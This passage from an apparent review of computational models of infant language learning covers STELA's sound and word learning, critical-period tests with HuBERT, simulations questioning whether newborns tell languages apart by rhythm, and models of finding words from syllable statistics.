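STELA stands for "statistical learning of early language acquisition". The model starts with a network trained by contrastive predictive coding. K-means, a clustering program, then places a fixed number of centre points among the vectors this network produces and replaces each vector with the number of its nearest centre. A recording of "bat" might become 17, 17, 17, 42, 42, 42, 8, 8. A second network learns to predict the next number. *ProsAudit, a prosodic benchmark for self-supervised speech models* (2023), which reused the trained models, reports that this second network is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory for earlier input.

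In the main experiment, as Räsänen describes it, Lavechin and colleagues trained models on English or French audiobooks, using 50 to 3,200 hours of speech per language. The largest amount was meant to correspond to about three years of a child's listening. They then gave every model the ABX test and the spot-the-word test in both languages.

After 50 hours of speech, the models discriminated the sounds of their own language with about 75 per cent accuracy. After 3,200 hours they reached just over 81 per cent, a gain of roughly one point each time the amount of speech doubled. Some of the early accuracy may owe little to training on speech, since the untrained networks of Poli and colleagues also scored above chance. But an untrained network has no native language, so this would not explain why STELA scored significantly higher on its own language than on the other one at every amount of training.

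It did much worse on words. After 3,200 hours it preferred the real word to the invented one on nearly 63 per cent of pairs, where guessing gives 50. Suppose that the model knew some words outright and guessed on the rest. If it knew a share k, its score would be

k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.63

which gives k = 0.26, or about a quarter of the words. All of the real words came from the model's own training data, so it had met every one of them. It did better on the words it had heard more often, as children do. However, its score was rising only slowly by the end, and Räsänen considers its word learning incomplete compared with a child's.

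In *Simulating Early Phonetic and Word Learning Without Linguistic Categories* (2025), Lavechin and colleagues propose that infants may not need phonemes, or a separate step that cuts speech into words, to begin learning words, and that such categories may be a result of learning. The units in models of this kind are not phonemes. They last about a quarter as long as a phoneme, according to *From Babble to Words* (2024), much like the clusters in the model of Schatz and colleagues. So a learner can start to tell words from non-words without phonemes. But a score of 63 per cent is evidence only about the start of word learning, and a learner might still need something like phonemes to get much further.

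### Foreign sounds get easier for the model

Infants get worse at telling apart some foreign sounds, but STELA steadily improved on the sounds of a language it wasn't trained on. For example, models trained on more English were better at discriminating French sounds.

Lavechin and colleagues reply that they tested the model on every contrast in the foreign language, while infant researchers mostly pick contrasts that the infant's own language lacks. French, for example, distinguishes the vowels of "tu" and "tout", and English does not. But both languages distinguish "p" from "s", so practice with English should help with that contrast in French. The average score can therefore rise even if the model gets worse at the contrasts English lacks. For example, if a French test has 100 contrasts and English lacks 10 of them, an English-trained model could improve from 70 to 76 per cent on the 90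 shared contrasts and drop from 70 to 60 per cent on the other 10, and its average would still rise from 70 to 74.4 per cent.

This reply is correct about the comparison, but it doesn't show that the model has such a hidden decline. Results on single contrasts suggest that it may not. Most of the Japanese-trained models tested on "r" and "l" improved or stayed level. Scoring STELA separately on the contrasts that its training language lacks would test this directly. So far, the audiobook models have been shown to match infants in having a native-language advantage, but not in how that advantage develops.

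### Recordings from a device the child wears

To study what a child hears, researchers put a small recorder on the child's chest and ask the family to go about its normal day. *Fifteen Years of Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings* (Peurey, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a session often lasts 8 to 16 hours. *BabyHuBERT* (Charlot, Kunze and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 80 per cent of the raw audio is silence, noise or other non-speech sound. The speech comes in short pieces, often muffled or from across the room, and people talk over one another.

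In 2024, Lavechin and colleagues trained STELA on English and French home recordings and ran the ABX test in both languages. The recordings were much harder for the model to learn from than audiobooks, and the native-language advantage did not appear as it had with audiobooks. The researchers then built three biases into the model, where a bias is anything that favours some solutions before the model is trained on any speech.

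One was the ability to separate speech from other sounds. A model without it spends most of its training predicting household noise, and may get good at that instead of at predicting speech.

Another was an ability to distinguish between speakers. In contrastive predictive coding, a model can often reject a false continuation just because it is in the wrong voice, so it learns about voices. If the program can tell speakers apart, it can take the false candidates from the same person as the true one, so that the model has to use what the person is saying instead of the voice.

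The third was data augmentation, which alters the recordings to add variety, commonly by shifting the pitch or adding an echo. Training a model on several altered versions of the same speech encourages it to ignore whatever the alterations change.

Räsänen reports that the three biases together restored only part of the native-language advantage. When Peurey and colleagues summarise the study, they mention only the separation of speech from other sounds. They say that a model may need biases of this sort to specialise in the language around it.

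Infants may well have the same biases, but the simulation doesn't show where they would get them. Charlot and colleagues, for instance, cut the non-speech in their training data from about 80 to about 8 per cent using a program trained on recordings in which people had labelled the speakers. Infants have no such labels, but they have two ears, can attend to one voice among several, and have an inner ear that adjusts to incoming sound. Räsänen points out that current models mostly lack these mechanisms, none of which is specific to language. A better model of hearing might therefore recover the rest of the advantage without any change in how the model learns language.

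The recorder may also be part of the problem. Peurey and colleagues mention that some families leave it on a table or even in a drawer. They also describe a test in which two cheap recorders that looked identical captured the same audio. A program that labels who is speaking got an F1 score of 45 per cent on one recording and 68 per cent on the other. F1 combines how much of the speech the program finds with how often its labels are right. A home recording is more realistic than an audiobook, but it contains only what one small microphone picked up, and some of what the model missed may have been clear enough to the child.

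Human listeners find the recordings difficult too. Charlot and colleagues compared two people's decisions about who was speaking, and their agreement had an F1 score of only 69.8 per cent. The team's model, BabyHuBERT, was trained on 13,164 hours of recordings from devices worn by children, in more than 40 languages. After further training with labels, it scored 64.2 per cent on this task, while a standard HuBERT first trained on clean adult speech scored 50.7 per cent after the same further training. Models can evidently learn a good deal from home recordings, given enough of them, but these scores don't show a native-language advantage, because a model can identify who is talking well without one.

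### How much speech a year of listening contains

To plot a model's progress against a child's age, we need to know how many hours of speech a child hears in a year, which nobody knows with any precision. Räsänen and Kocharov (2025), in *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input*, cite an estimate by Coffey and colleagues that ranges from a few hours a year to several thousand. Most of that range comes from disagreement about what counts as input. The total is much higher if a child can learn from conversations between adults in the next room than if only speech addressed to the child counts. It also varies a great deal between families.

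Poli and colleagues use a narrower range for the first year, 60 to 1,000 hours, but it is still so wide that a simulated age is nearly meaningless. At 1,000 hours a year, STELA's 3,200 hours correspond to a little over three years, which is how Lavechin and colleagues treat them. At 60 hours a year, they correspond to 53 years. The 50 hours that gave 75 per cent accuracy could be the first eighteen days of life or the first ten months.

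STELA's native-language score was higher than its foreign-language score at every amount of speech, so that result holds however we convert hours of speech into months of age. The mismatch with infants over foreign sounds also holds, because it concerns the direction of change. But a claim that the model's word scores are too low for a three-year-old depends on the conversion. If the low estimates of how much speech children hear are right, the model has had far more speech than any three-year-old, and its result on words looks even worse.

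### Changing one thing at a time

Home recordings are noisier than audiobooks and have more speakers, shorter sentences and caregivers who talk in a different style. Any of these differences could have removed the native-language advantage, and comparing the two kinds of recording can't show which of them mattered. Li and colleagues had already found, with the clustering model, that changing the number of speakers alone could change the course of learning.

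Räsänen and Kocharov propose generating the speech instead. They trained a language model on transcripts of what caregivers said to children, along with each child's age. The model can generate new utterances suitable for a child of a given age, and a speech synthesiser turns them into speech in a chosen style. This gives researchers as much speech as they want, with perfect transcripts and no private conversations. They can vary the words and the delivery separately, for example by changing the delivery of the same words from neutral to expressive, or by replacing the talk to children with stories from books. They can also add as much background noise as the experiment needs afterwards.

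Existing collections allow far less control than this, and few are large enough. One popular set of English audiobooks has 960 hours of speech, and the Providence corpus, a well-known collection of everyday talk between caregivers and children at home, has 364. Such collections also tend to have far more speakers than one child would hear.

Räsänen and Kocharov argue that the method isn't circular, even though one statistical model learns from the output of another, because the two models have different roles. The generator models the caregiver, so it can be trained on written text, with labels and far more data than a child gets. Only the learner has to work under an infant's conditions, and its only input is sound. This seems right, but generated speech can only contain what the transcripts and the synthesiser put into it. If real caregivers do something helpful that neither one captures,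 such as lengthening a word when the child looks puzzled, it will be missing from the learner's input. Earlier work by Khorrami and Räsänen is somewhat reassuring, because the broad results of learning from synthetic speech also held for real speech.

In their first simulations, Räsänen and Kocharov varied the content and speaking style of the generated speech and found that this changed what the model learned about sounds and words. They present the simulations as a demonstration of the method. Researchers could use the same method to settle the question that the home recordings raised. They could generate English and French caregiver speech, add noise in steps, and see how much noise it takes to remove the native-language advantage.

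### Hearing a second language later

All of these models were trained on one language. People who start a second language as adults rarely acquire a native accent, while those who start as small children often do. People can also lose a first language if they stop hearing it early enough. Korean children adopted by French families before the age of ten later performed poorly on tests of recognising Korean. Many researchers explain both facts by a critical period, a stage of life after which learning a language gets harder. They disagree about the cause. The brain may become less flexible as it matures on a biological schedule, or learning one language may itself make the learner less flexible.

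A computer model doesn't mature unless someone programs it to, so if it still has more trouble with a second language the later it starts, learning alone is enough to produce the effect. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) tested this in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* They used HuBERT, which learns to predict which group of similar sounds each masked stretch of audio belongs to. They trained it on home recordings of parents talking to small children, after removing the children's own speech. The English and Japanese versions had 106.5 hours per language, and the English and French versions had 81.6.

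The researchers saved each model at ten points during its training on the first language, from 5,000 steps to 120,000, where a step is one adjustment of the network's weights. They then trained each saved copy for 120,000 steps on the second language, either alone or mixed with the first. A copy saved late stands for a person who started the second language late. Every test was an ABX test on English sounds. It measured how well the model had learned English when English was the second language, and how much English the model had kept when it was the first.

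The results were the opposite of the human ones. Models that started training on English later generally did better at it than those that started earlier, or about equally well. When English training came first and then stopped, the models trained on it longest lost the most English ability, while those trained on it only briefly improved at English during their later training on Japanese or French. Mixing some English into the later training largely prevented the loss.

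Koga and colleagues conclude that statistical learning doesn't inevitably produce a critical period. Their experiment supports this, because the kind of network they tested learns statistically and doesn't have one. They also take the result to imply that explaining critical periods requires innate mechanisms. Results from one kind of network can't establish that, because another learner might become less flexible through learning alone.

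The model that started its second language earliest may have done badly because of how it was trained. HuBERT learns by predicting group numbers, and in the second language these came from the saved copy of the first-language model. A copy saved after 5,000 steps had barely begun to learn, so it probably supplied poor groups. A bilingual baby has no similar problem. Koga and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect limits of this training method. One sign of such limits is that no model that began with Japanese or French matched a model trained only on English, however early it switched.

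HuBERT may also have been an unpromising choice. Koga and colleagues report that in earlier studies, contrastive predictive coding showed native-language effects after training on clean speech, but not after training on noisy speech from children's homes. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 did not show them even after training on clean speech, and no one had yet tested them after training on speech to children. They describe the effect in contrastive predictive coding as a decrease in the ability to discriminate foreign sounds, as in humans. But in STELA's audiobook results, that ability rose, and only the gap between the two languages resembled the human pattern. If the first language has little effect on how HuBERT discriminates sounds, it's not surprising that longer training on that language doesn't make the next one harder.

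How much a model seems to have forgotten may also depend on which layer is tested. *Lost but not erased* (2026) imitates international adoption by switching a model from one language to another, for instance from German to French. The researchers trained a classifier, called a probe, to identify speech sounds from the model's internal layers. The switched models did better than models without the early exposure. Their lead was largest in the early layers, which represent sound in a more acoustic form, and shrank in the deeper ones. Some of the lead came from having heard any language of the same family, since control models with a related early language also did well. But the switched models were still significantly ahead of these controls in the early layers and in the middle layers that represent phonemes, though not in the deepest. Koga and colleagues tested only HuBERT's ninth layer,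 which they chose because it represents phonemes well, so a first language that seemed partly forgotten there could have left clearer traces in earlier layers.

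## Newborns telling languages apart, and whether rhythm explains it

Infants take months to show a native-language advantage for single sounds, but within days of birth they can tell some languages apart, including languages they have never heard. Most researchers have explained this early ability by the rhythm of speech. Early computer simulations seemed to confirm that explanation, but none tested whether a model without access to rhythm would do just as well.

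### What the newborns noticed

Nazzi, Bertoncini and Mehler (1998), in *Language Discrimination by Newborns*, tested babies about three days old from French-speaking families in a Paris maternity hospital. They used the sucking method, with sentences instead of syllables. Once a baby's sucking rate had dropped by a quarter, some babies heard a new language from two new speakers. The control group heard two new speakers of the same language, which shows how much of any reaction is due to the change of voice.

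A low-pass filter removed sound above 400 hertz from all the sentences. Filtered speech keeps its melody and timing but loses most of the detail that distinguishes one vowel or consonant from another.

The babies sucked 9.8 more times per minute when the language changed between English and Japanese, compared with 1.4 more in the control group. Sucking did not increase significantly when the language changed between English and Dutch. In a third experiment, the babies heard sentences from two languages mixed together, then sentences from two others. Sucking rose by 10.9 per minute when the languages changed from English and Dutch to Spanish and Italian, or the reverse. It rose by only 2.2 when the same sentences were paired differently, for example with a change from English and Spanish to Dutch and Italian.

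This influential result rests on limited evidence. Of the 259 babies tested, 147 dropped out, mostly because they fell asleep or sucked too little. In the third experiment, the groups differed significantly over the first three minutes after the change (p = 0.02), but not over the first two (p = 0.11), the period that the other experiments used. The babies did not react to Dutch, but they may have heard a difference too small to affect their sucking.

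### Why rhythm seemed to be the answer

Phonologists, who study the sound systems of languages, had long sorted languages into three rhythm classes. English and Dutch are "stress-timed", Spanish, Italian and French "syllable-timed", and Japanese "mora-timed". A mora is a unit of length no longer than a syllable. "Nippon", for example, has two syllables but four morae. In the original theory, stressed syllables come at equal intervals in the first class, syllables in the second and morae in the third. Measurements did not find these equal intervals, but phonologists kept the classes and redefined them by other properties, such as which kinds of syllable a language allows and whether its unstressed vowels weaken.

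The newborns' reactions followed these rhythm classes. French babies reacted to a change from English to Japanese, so Nazzi and colleagues ruled out the explanation that newborns can recognise only their native language. They also ruled out an ability to tell any two languages apart, because the babies did not react to a change from English to Dutch. That left rhythm, though they wrote that future research would have to show whether it was the critical factor. The babies needed only about seven minutes with the first language, which suggested to Nazzi and colleagues that they might be picking up something very simple.

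Other researchers built the prosodic bootstrapping hypothesis on this result. It holds that infants are sensitive to rhythm from birth, learn the rhythm of their own language early, and use it to learn other things, such as where words begin. English words mostly start with a stressed syllable, so an infant who has learned this could guess that a stressed syllable begins a new word. Researchers have also used rhythm to explain when bilingual infants learn to distinguish certain vowels. *Predicting language outcome at birth* states as fact that newborns discriminate unfamiliar languages "on the basis of their different rhythms".

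### Rhythm and overall amounts

Rhythm is a pattern in time, so it depends on the order of sounds. But the only acoustic measurements that researchers have compared directly with the newborns' behaviour do not depend on order in this way. Franck Ramus, Marina Nespor and Jacques Mehler proposed them in 1999. One, %V, is the percentage of an utterance that consists of vowels. The other, ΔC, is the standard deviation of the lengths of its consonant stretches.

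Suppose an utterance has consonant stretches of 50, 150 and 100 milliseconds and vowel stretches of 80, 120 and 100. Vowels take up 300 of the 600 milliseconds, so %V is 50. The consonant stretches average 100 milliseconds, and

ΔC = √[((50 − 100)² + (150 − 100)² + (100 − 100)²) ÷ 3] ≈ 41 milliseconds

Languages differ on these measures partly because English, for example, allows clusters such as "str", while Japanese has simpler syllables. Both numbers stay the same if the stretches come in a different order, so a newborn could react to a change in the overall share of vowels without following any pattern in time.

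### The early simulations and the missing control

In 2000, Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus trained a small recurrent network on hand-annotated speech. The network reproduced the newborns' pattern, and they concluded that its recurrent connections had captured the rhythmic sequence of vowels and consonants. They did not test a model without access to the sequence.

Carbajal, Fér and Dupoux (2016), in *Modeling language discrimination in infants using i-vector representations*, used real recordings. Their model sorts short slices of speech into clusters, then calculates how far the clusters would have to shift to fit each new sentence. It summarises each shift in a list of numbers called an i-vector. A sentence in a language unlike the training speech should need a different shift from one in a similar language. The model separated English from French, which belong to different rhythm classes,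 better than Spanish from Catalan, which belong to the same one.

An i-vector by itself has no information about the order of the slices, so the researchers added measurements of how the sound changes over about 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable. They credited these measurements with the model's success but did not run the model without them. A later paper, *Is the Language Familiarity Effect gradual?* (2022), still lists rhythm among the things i-vectors capture, although it notes that they don't represent order in time.

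In *Language Discrimination May Not Rely on Rhythm*, Famularo, Aboelata and colleagues ran the control by testing i-vector models with and without the 200-millisecond measurements on English paired with Dutch, Italian and French. Both versions separated English from Italian and French better than from Dutch. The recordings were not ideal, because a single bilingual speaker read both languages in each pair. English and French were also unusually easy to separate from the raw sound alone, so the recordings may have differed in ways that had little to do with language.

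### Scrambling the speech

*Newborns' Language Discrimination May Not Reflect Sensitivity to Speech Rhythm* (Famularo, Aboelata and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study with many speakers and the same language pairs that the newborns had heard. The researchers trained the models on French, the language the babies had also learned from, and then tested them on other languages.

They compared three kinds of model. The first was a clustering model with 50 clusters, similar to the one that Schatz and colleagues used for "r" and "l". It learned from an hour of French and treats every slice of sound separately, so it cannot represent rhythm. The second was the i-vector model, which also learned from an hour of speech. The third was a small recurrent network that predicts the sound 90 milliseconds ahead. It learned from 100 hours of French and processes speech in order, so it could in principle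 learn rhythm. The researchers tested this network before training and at three points during it. They also ran the same tests on the raw acoustic measurements, without any model. In most tests, these measurements divided the sound into only eight frequency bands, which is enough to separate vowels from consonants but blurs the differences between vowels.

The test was a version of ABX that used whole sentences, with A and X in one language and B in another. The researchers chose by ear 100 clear sentences per language from a public collection and drew 3,000 random trials for each model and condition. Each language was the correct answer in half of the trials.

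To remove rhythm, the researchers randomly shuffled the slices of each test sentence, which were 10 milliseconds apart. Syllables come about four to eight times a second, so each normally spans a dozen slices or more, and shuffling breaks them up along with the patterns of stress and phrasing. Roughly all that remains is the amount of each kind of sound in the sentence. The shuffled sentence keeps its %V, because it has as many vowel slices as before, but not its ΔC, because the original consonant stretches no longer exist.

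With unfiltered speech, every model and every set of raw measurements produced significantly fewer errors in telling English from Japanese than in telling English from Dutch, whether or not the slices were in order. This was also true of the untrained network, although the paper does not discuss it separately. The raw measurements are the most direct evidence that the pattern is already present in the recordings, so a model can reproduce it without learning anything from French.

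The researchers also repeated the experiment with groups of two languages, comparing English and Dutch with Spanish and Italian, and then English and Spanish with Dutch and Italian. Both comparisons use the same sentences, so a quirk in one language's recordings is less likely to explain the difference between their results. The table shows whether unfiltered speech gave the same pattern as in newborns, with significantly fewer errors when the languages or groups differed in rhythm class.

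| Tested | Pairs, in order | Pairs, order removed | Groups, in order | Groups, order removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clustering model | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Recurrent network | yes | yes | not significant | yes, at all three amounts of training |
| i-vector model | yes | yes | yes | not significant when scrambled; yes without the 200-millisecond measurements |

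Shuffling slices of the speech sometimes improved the models' match with newborns. Famularo and colleagues suggest that this is because the network compared one-second extracts. One second of normal speech may happen to contain a long vowel or a cluster of consonants, whereas one second of shuffled slices is closer to an average of the whole sentence. If the models rely on averages, shuffling should help them.

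The differences are small. Famularo and colleagues show the error rates only in charts, on a scale from 44 to 51 per cent, so even the best results are close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. An error rate of 46 per cent, for example, would mean 1,620 correct trials out of 3,000, only 120 more than chance. The error bars on the trained models' results show how much the results vary between models trained on different French recordings, but not how much they would change with another 100 sentences per language, which could matter with differences this small.

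The simulations nevertheless show that overall properties of the sound are enough to produce the newborns' pattern, so the pattern alone is not evidence that newborns perceive rhythm. Newborns could still use rhythm, even where a simpler cue would be enough. The scrambling experiment doesn't identify the simpler cue. The share of vowels is a plausible candidate, but the researchers did not vary it on its own.

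### Where the models differ from newborns

The models were much less reliable with filtered speech, which is what the newborns heard. In the tests on pairs of languages, the recurrent network showed no difference between Japanese and Dutch, and the clustering model gave mixed results. In the tests on groups, only the raw eight-band measurements and the i-vector model built on them consistently matched the newborns. Famularo and colleagues point out that the models had learned from unfiltered speech, so a filtered sentence with all its upper bands empty was unlike anything in their training. Babies have some experience of muffled speech from the womb. This explanation is reasonable, and training the models on filtered French would be a simple way to test it, but no one has done so yet.

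Several models also separated English from Dutch better than chance, while the newborns showed no significant reaction to this pair. Famularo and colleagues argue that only the relative difficulty of the language pairs can be compared between models and newborns, since a baby may not react to a difference that an ABX test detects. They do not test this linking assumption, though it seems plausible.

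The models could tell two languages apart even when the recordings were played backwards. In earlier experiments, infants who could distinguish the languages in normal speech could not do so in backward speech. Reversing a sentence doesn't change its share of vowels, so infants who relied on that share should still succeed. Famularo and colleagues suggest that backward speech is so unnatural that infants may not be able to extract the usual information from it. The infants' failure is also a problem for simple versions of the rhythm explanation, because reversal leaves ΔC and the rate at which loudness rises and falls unchanged too.

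### Other evidence that newborns hear rhythm

The clearest evidence that newborns are sensitive to rhythm comes from experiments without speech. Newborns respond to the difference between sequences of pure tones that alternate in a strong-weak or a weak-strong pattern. Only the order of the tones differs, so newborns could not detect the difference from an average over each sequence. Famularo and colleagues accept that newborns are sensitive to rhythm in this sense, and dispute only that they use it to tell languages apart.

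Some researchers have tried to isolate rhythm by resynthesis, using a computer to replace the original speech sounds with a few standard ones. French adults could tell English from Japanese when every consonant became "s", every vowel became "a" and the pitch was flat. They failed when the whole sentence became one long "a" with its original melody, which suggests that the alternation of consonants and vowels matters more than the melody. Newborns have also told Dutch from Japanese in resynthesised speech with flat pitch, though less clearly than with the original melody. Resynthesis prevents listeners from relying on particular consonants or vowels, but a string of "sa" syllables still has the same share of vowels as the original sentence. Unlike scrambling, it therefore can't separate the effect of rhythm from that of the overall share of vowels.

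In an unpublished experiment, researchers cut silent videos of people speaking English or French into 200-millisecond pieces, shuffled the pieces and showed the result to infants. Four-month-olds could still tell the languages apart, but eight-month-olds could not. This fits the idea that younger infants need the order of the movements less than older ones do, though each piece was long enough to keep a syllable's worth of movement. Studies of infants' brain activity are also compatible with this idea. In one, responses to different languages differed in a fast frequency range that researchers associate with single speech sounds, but not in the slower ranges that correspond to syllables.

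The languages in the 2026 study barely differed in rhythm by one common measure, the rate at which loudness rises and falls at roughly the pace of syllables. Famularo and colleagues infer from this that newborns probably could not have used such a cue either. But they used short recordings from many volunteers, whereas Nazzi and colleagues had chosen a few speakers with similar voices. If the volunteers' recordings contained little usable rhythm, scrambling removed little of it, and the experiment could not show whether the models can benefit from rhythm.

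At least one model's results depended on the order of the slices. In *Examining the Role of Speech Rhythm in Newborn Language Discrimination*, Famularo (2025) built a network whose first stages imitate the ear and the auditory part of the brain, with filters tuned to how quickly sound energy rises and falls. After learning to reconstruct about 20 hours of French speech, the network separated English from Japanese better than English from Dutch. That difference shrank or disappeared when the slices were out of order.

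Famularo then blocked some of the filters to find out which speeds mattered. Japanese was still reliably easier than Dutch to separate from English when the model kept only changes faster than 25 per second, but not when it kept only those slower than 5 per second, close to the pace of syllables. The model therefore needed timing, but on a scale shorter than most vowels and consonants, which is not the kind of timing the rhythm theory describes. The result also depended on the training task. A network with the same first stages, trained to separate speech from music, showed at most a marginal version of the newborns' pattern on pairs of languages, and the reverse pattern on mixed groups.

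These simulations cast doubt on the claim, used in theories of word learning, that infants start by classifying languages by rhythm. English-learning infants use stress to find words at seven and a half months, but they may have learned to do so without first classifying languages by rhythm. Other findings also fit poorly with early mastery of rhythm. For instance, the timing of English-speaking children's speech is closer to Italian than to adult English until they are 11 or 12, though children may perceive a rhythm long before they can produce it.

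A direct test would play newborns speech without its rhythm. Researchers can't use the scrambled sentences for this, because turning the shuffled slices back into sound produces a harsh noise that babies are unlikely to suck to hear. Famularo mentions early work on other ways of removing particular timing patterns from speech. Another test would check whether newborns can tell apart languages that differ in rhythm but have similar overall amounts of each kind of sound, or languages that have similar rhythm but differ in those amounts.

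## Finding words in continuous speech from syllable statistics

Infants can't rely on stress alone to find words, because it marks the beginnings of words only in some languages, and they must first learn whether their language is one of them. Speakers don't reliably pause between words either. Aslin and Saffran add that parents rarely say single words on their own, and that an infant who hears two syllables in isolation can't know whether they are one word or two.

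The order of syllables is a cue in any language. In "pretty baby", "ty" often follows "pre" because the two belong to one word, whereas "ba" is only one of many syllables that can follow "ty". Transitional probability measures this. For a syllable X and a syllable Y, it is

transitional probability from X to Y = (times Y comes directly after X) ÷ (times X occurs)

The probability that one syllable will follow another tends to be high inside words and low between them. The linguist Zellig Harris had worked with a similar idea in 1955, but it was unclear whether a baby could use it on speech arriving at three or four syllables a second.

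### Two minutes of invented words

Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, played babies from English-speaking homes a two-minute stream made of four invented words. Each word occurred 45 times, in random order but never twice in a row. A speech synthesiser read the stream in a monotone at 270 syllables a minute, with no pauses or stress. Within a word, each syllable always led to the same next syllable, a transitional probability of 1. The last syllable of a word could lead to the first syllable of any of the other three words, with a probability of about 0.33 each.

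In the head-turn booth, the infants then heard one three-syllable string at a time, repeated for as long as they looked towards the sound, up to 15 seconds. In the first experiment, 24 infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to "nonwords", which had the same syllables in an order that never occurred in the stream. The difference shows that they had noticed something about the order.

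In the second experiment, the words were "pabiku", "tibudo", "golatu" and "daropi". Another 24 infants heard words and part-words, which join the end of one word to the beginning of another. "Pigola", for example, occurs in the stream whenever "golatu" follows "daropi". The infants had heard the part-words too, but they still listened to them longer, for 7.60 seconds compared with 6.77 for the words. Half of the infants had heard a different stream in which "pigola" was a word and "pabiku" a part-word, so a general liking for certain syllables can't explain the result. The differences in both experiments were statistically significant (p < 0.04 and p < 0.03), but each was less than a second.

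The infants listened longer to the strings they knew less well, whereas the infants in Jusczyk and Aslin's study had listened longer to passages with familiar words. *Statistical Cues in Language Acquisition* (1996), a conference paper on 16 infants, offers the explanation that infants of this age usually prefer what is somewhat familiar but may tire of sounds they have learned well. This is reasonable, but it means the theory doesn't predict which strings infants will prefer.

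Infants in the second experiment could have told words from part-words by frequency alone. Each word occurred 45 times in the stream, while a part-word, which occurs only when one particular word follows another, occurred about 15 times. Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998), in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, removed this difference by playing two of the words twice as often as the other two. A part-word made from the two common words then occurred as often as a rare word, and infants still told them apart. Aslin and Saffran accept that learners can also use the frequency of syllable pairs.

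### The same test with Italian sentences

In the 1996 stream, every word had three syllables, and a repeated syllable such as "bi" sounded much the same each time. Mersad and Nazzi (2012) discuss the suspicion that infants succeeded only because the words were all the same length, which makes the probability of the next syllable drop after every third syllable. As evidence against this, they cite two 2009 studies by Bruna Pelucchi, Jessica Hay and Jenny Saffran.

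Pelucchi and colleagues played Italian to eight-month-olds from English-speaking homes, to whom the language was new. According to the review *Statistical Learning Across Development*, the infants heard about two minutes of fluent sentences, spoken the way adults speak to babies. Swingley and Algayres (2024) report in *Computational Modeling of the Segmentation of Sentence Stimuli* that each passage contained four words six times each: "bici" (bike), "casa" (house), "fuga" (escape) and "melo" (apple tree).

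The four words were equally frequent, but in one passage "bi" and "ca" also occurred 12 times each as parts of other words. The transitional probabilities inside "bici" and "fuga" were therefore

from "bi" to "ci": 6 ÷ (6 + 12) = 6/18 ≈ 0.33

from "fu" to "ga": 6 ÷ 6 = 1

Other infants heard a passage in which "fu" and "me" had the extra occurrences, so each word was high-probability for some infants and low-probability for others. In the test, infants listened longer to the high-probability words.

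The second study instead added extra occurrences of the second syllables, such as "ci" and "sa". "Bi" was now always followed by "ci", so the transitional probability inside all four words was 1. The words differed in backward transitional probability, which for "bici" is the share of "ci" occurrences that came right after "bi". It was 6/18 for "bici" and 6/6 for "fuga", and infants again listened longer to words like "fuga".

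Mersad and Nazzi limit their conclusion to two-syllable words with a strong-weak stress pattern, the most common in English. Stress may have helped the infants find the Italian words, but all four words had the same pattern, so stress can't explain why the infants treated them differently.

### Tracking probabilities or storing chunks

The usual explanation is that infants recognise each syllable, count how often it follows each of the others, and place a word boundary where a syllable is unlikely to follow the one before it. Another is that they remember recurring pieces of speech. Both explanations predate most speech models, and each has a well-known computer model.

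The model for tracking probabilities is a small recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman described in 1990. It read text without spaces, one letter at a time, and learned to predict the next letter. Its errors rose at the first letter of each new word. We can work out what a perfect predictor would do with the 1996 stream by measuring its surprise at each syllable, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that syllable:

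inside a word: −log₂(1) = 0 bits

at the start of a word: −log₂(1/3) ≈ 1.58 bits

A learner who placed a boundary wherever the next syllable suddenly became harder to predict would find all the words. The network itself only predicts what comes next and stores no words.

PARSER, which Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter published in 1998, is the best-known chunking model. It reads a stream of syllables one, two or three units at a time, choosing the number at random, and stores each group as a chunk with a weight. The weight grows when the chunk recurs, fades with time, and drops further when PARSER reads a different chunk containing some of the same syllables. Once a chunk is heavy enough, PARSER treats it as a single unit when reading the rest of the stream. The part-word "pigola" has only about 15 chances to gain weight, while the word "golatu" has 45, so part-words tend to disappear and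 words remain.

PARSER never calculates transitional probabilities, but it is sensitive to the same patterns. Each time "bi" or "ci" occurs outside "bici", it may end up in another chunk, which weakens "bici". The effect of extra occurrences of "ci" matters for the second Italian study, whose results are hard to explain with a network that only predicts forwards. "Ci" follows "bi" every time, just as "ga" follows "fu", so such a network has little basis for distinguishing "bici" from "fuga".

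*TRACX* describes a neural network that forms chunks without keeping a list of them. The network learns to reproduce each pair of neighbouring items. When it reproduces a pair accurately, it has in effect recognised the pair, and it then uses its internal code for the pair as a single item. In nine simulations of experiments on infants and adults, the network matched human segmentation better than PARSER or a simple recurrent network like Elman's. The paper also includes a new experiment on how eight-month-olds use backward transitional probabilities.

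All three models take symbols as input, so someone has already decided where each syllable begins and which recordings count as "bi", whereas an infant has to work both out from sound.

### A predictive model that hears the stream

In *Statistical Learning in Speech*, Rohrlich and O'Reilly (2021) repeated the 1996 experiment on a network that takes in sound. They arranged its layers to imitate the brain's auditory areas and their connections with the thalamus, which relays sensory signals. The network runs in 100-millisecond cycles. It predicts the incoming sound during the first 75 milliseconds and receives the actual sound during the last 25, and it learns from the difference between the two.

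The original sound files were not available, so the researchers recreated "pabiku" and the other three words of the second experiment with another synthesiser, guided by a small sample of the original speech. The new stream ran at about 3.25 syllables a second instead of 4.5. They first trained the network on ordinary English sentences from 128 women to stand in for an infant's earlier experience. They then trained it on the invented words. They repeated the procedure 25 times with different random settings.

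After 180 words, the number the infants had heard, the network predicted the first tenth of a second of a syllable better when the syllable continued a word than when it began one, and the difference was highly significant. Before exposure to any of the invented words, the network had shown the opposite pattern, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that four words are a very small test set, and that some of the syllables were probably easier to predict than others for reasons unrelated to the words. This initial bias ran against the expected result, so it can't explain the difference found after 180 words.

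A network can therefore learn the statistics of the stream from sound, without marked syllables. It's harder to say that the network behaved like the infants, because their tests differed. The infants heard isolated words and part-words, and the experimenters timed how long they listened. The researchers tested the network on further continuous speech and measured its prediction accuracy. They acknowledge that the model has no equivalent of listening time, and suggest that successful and failed predictions both affect attention.

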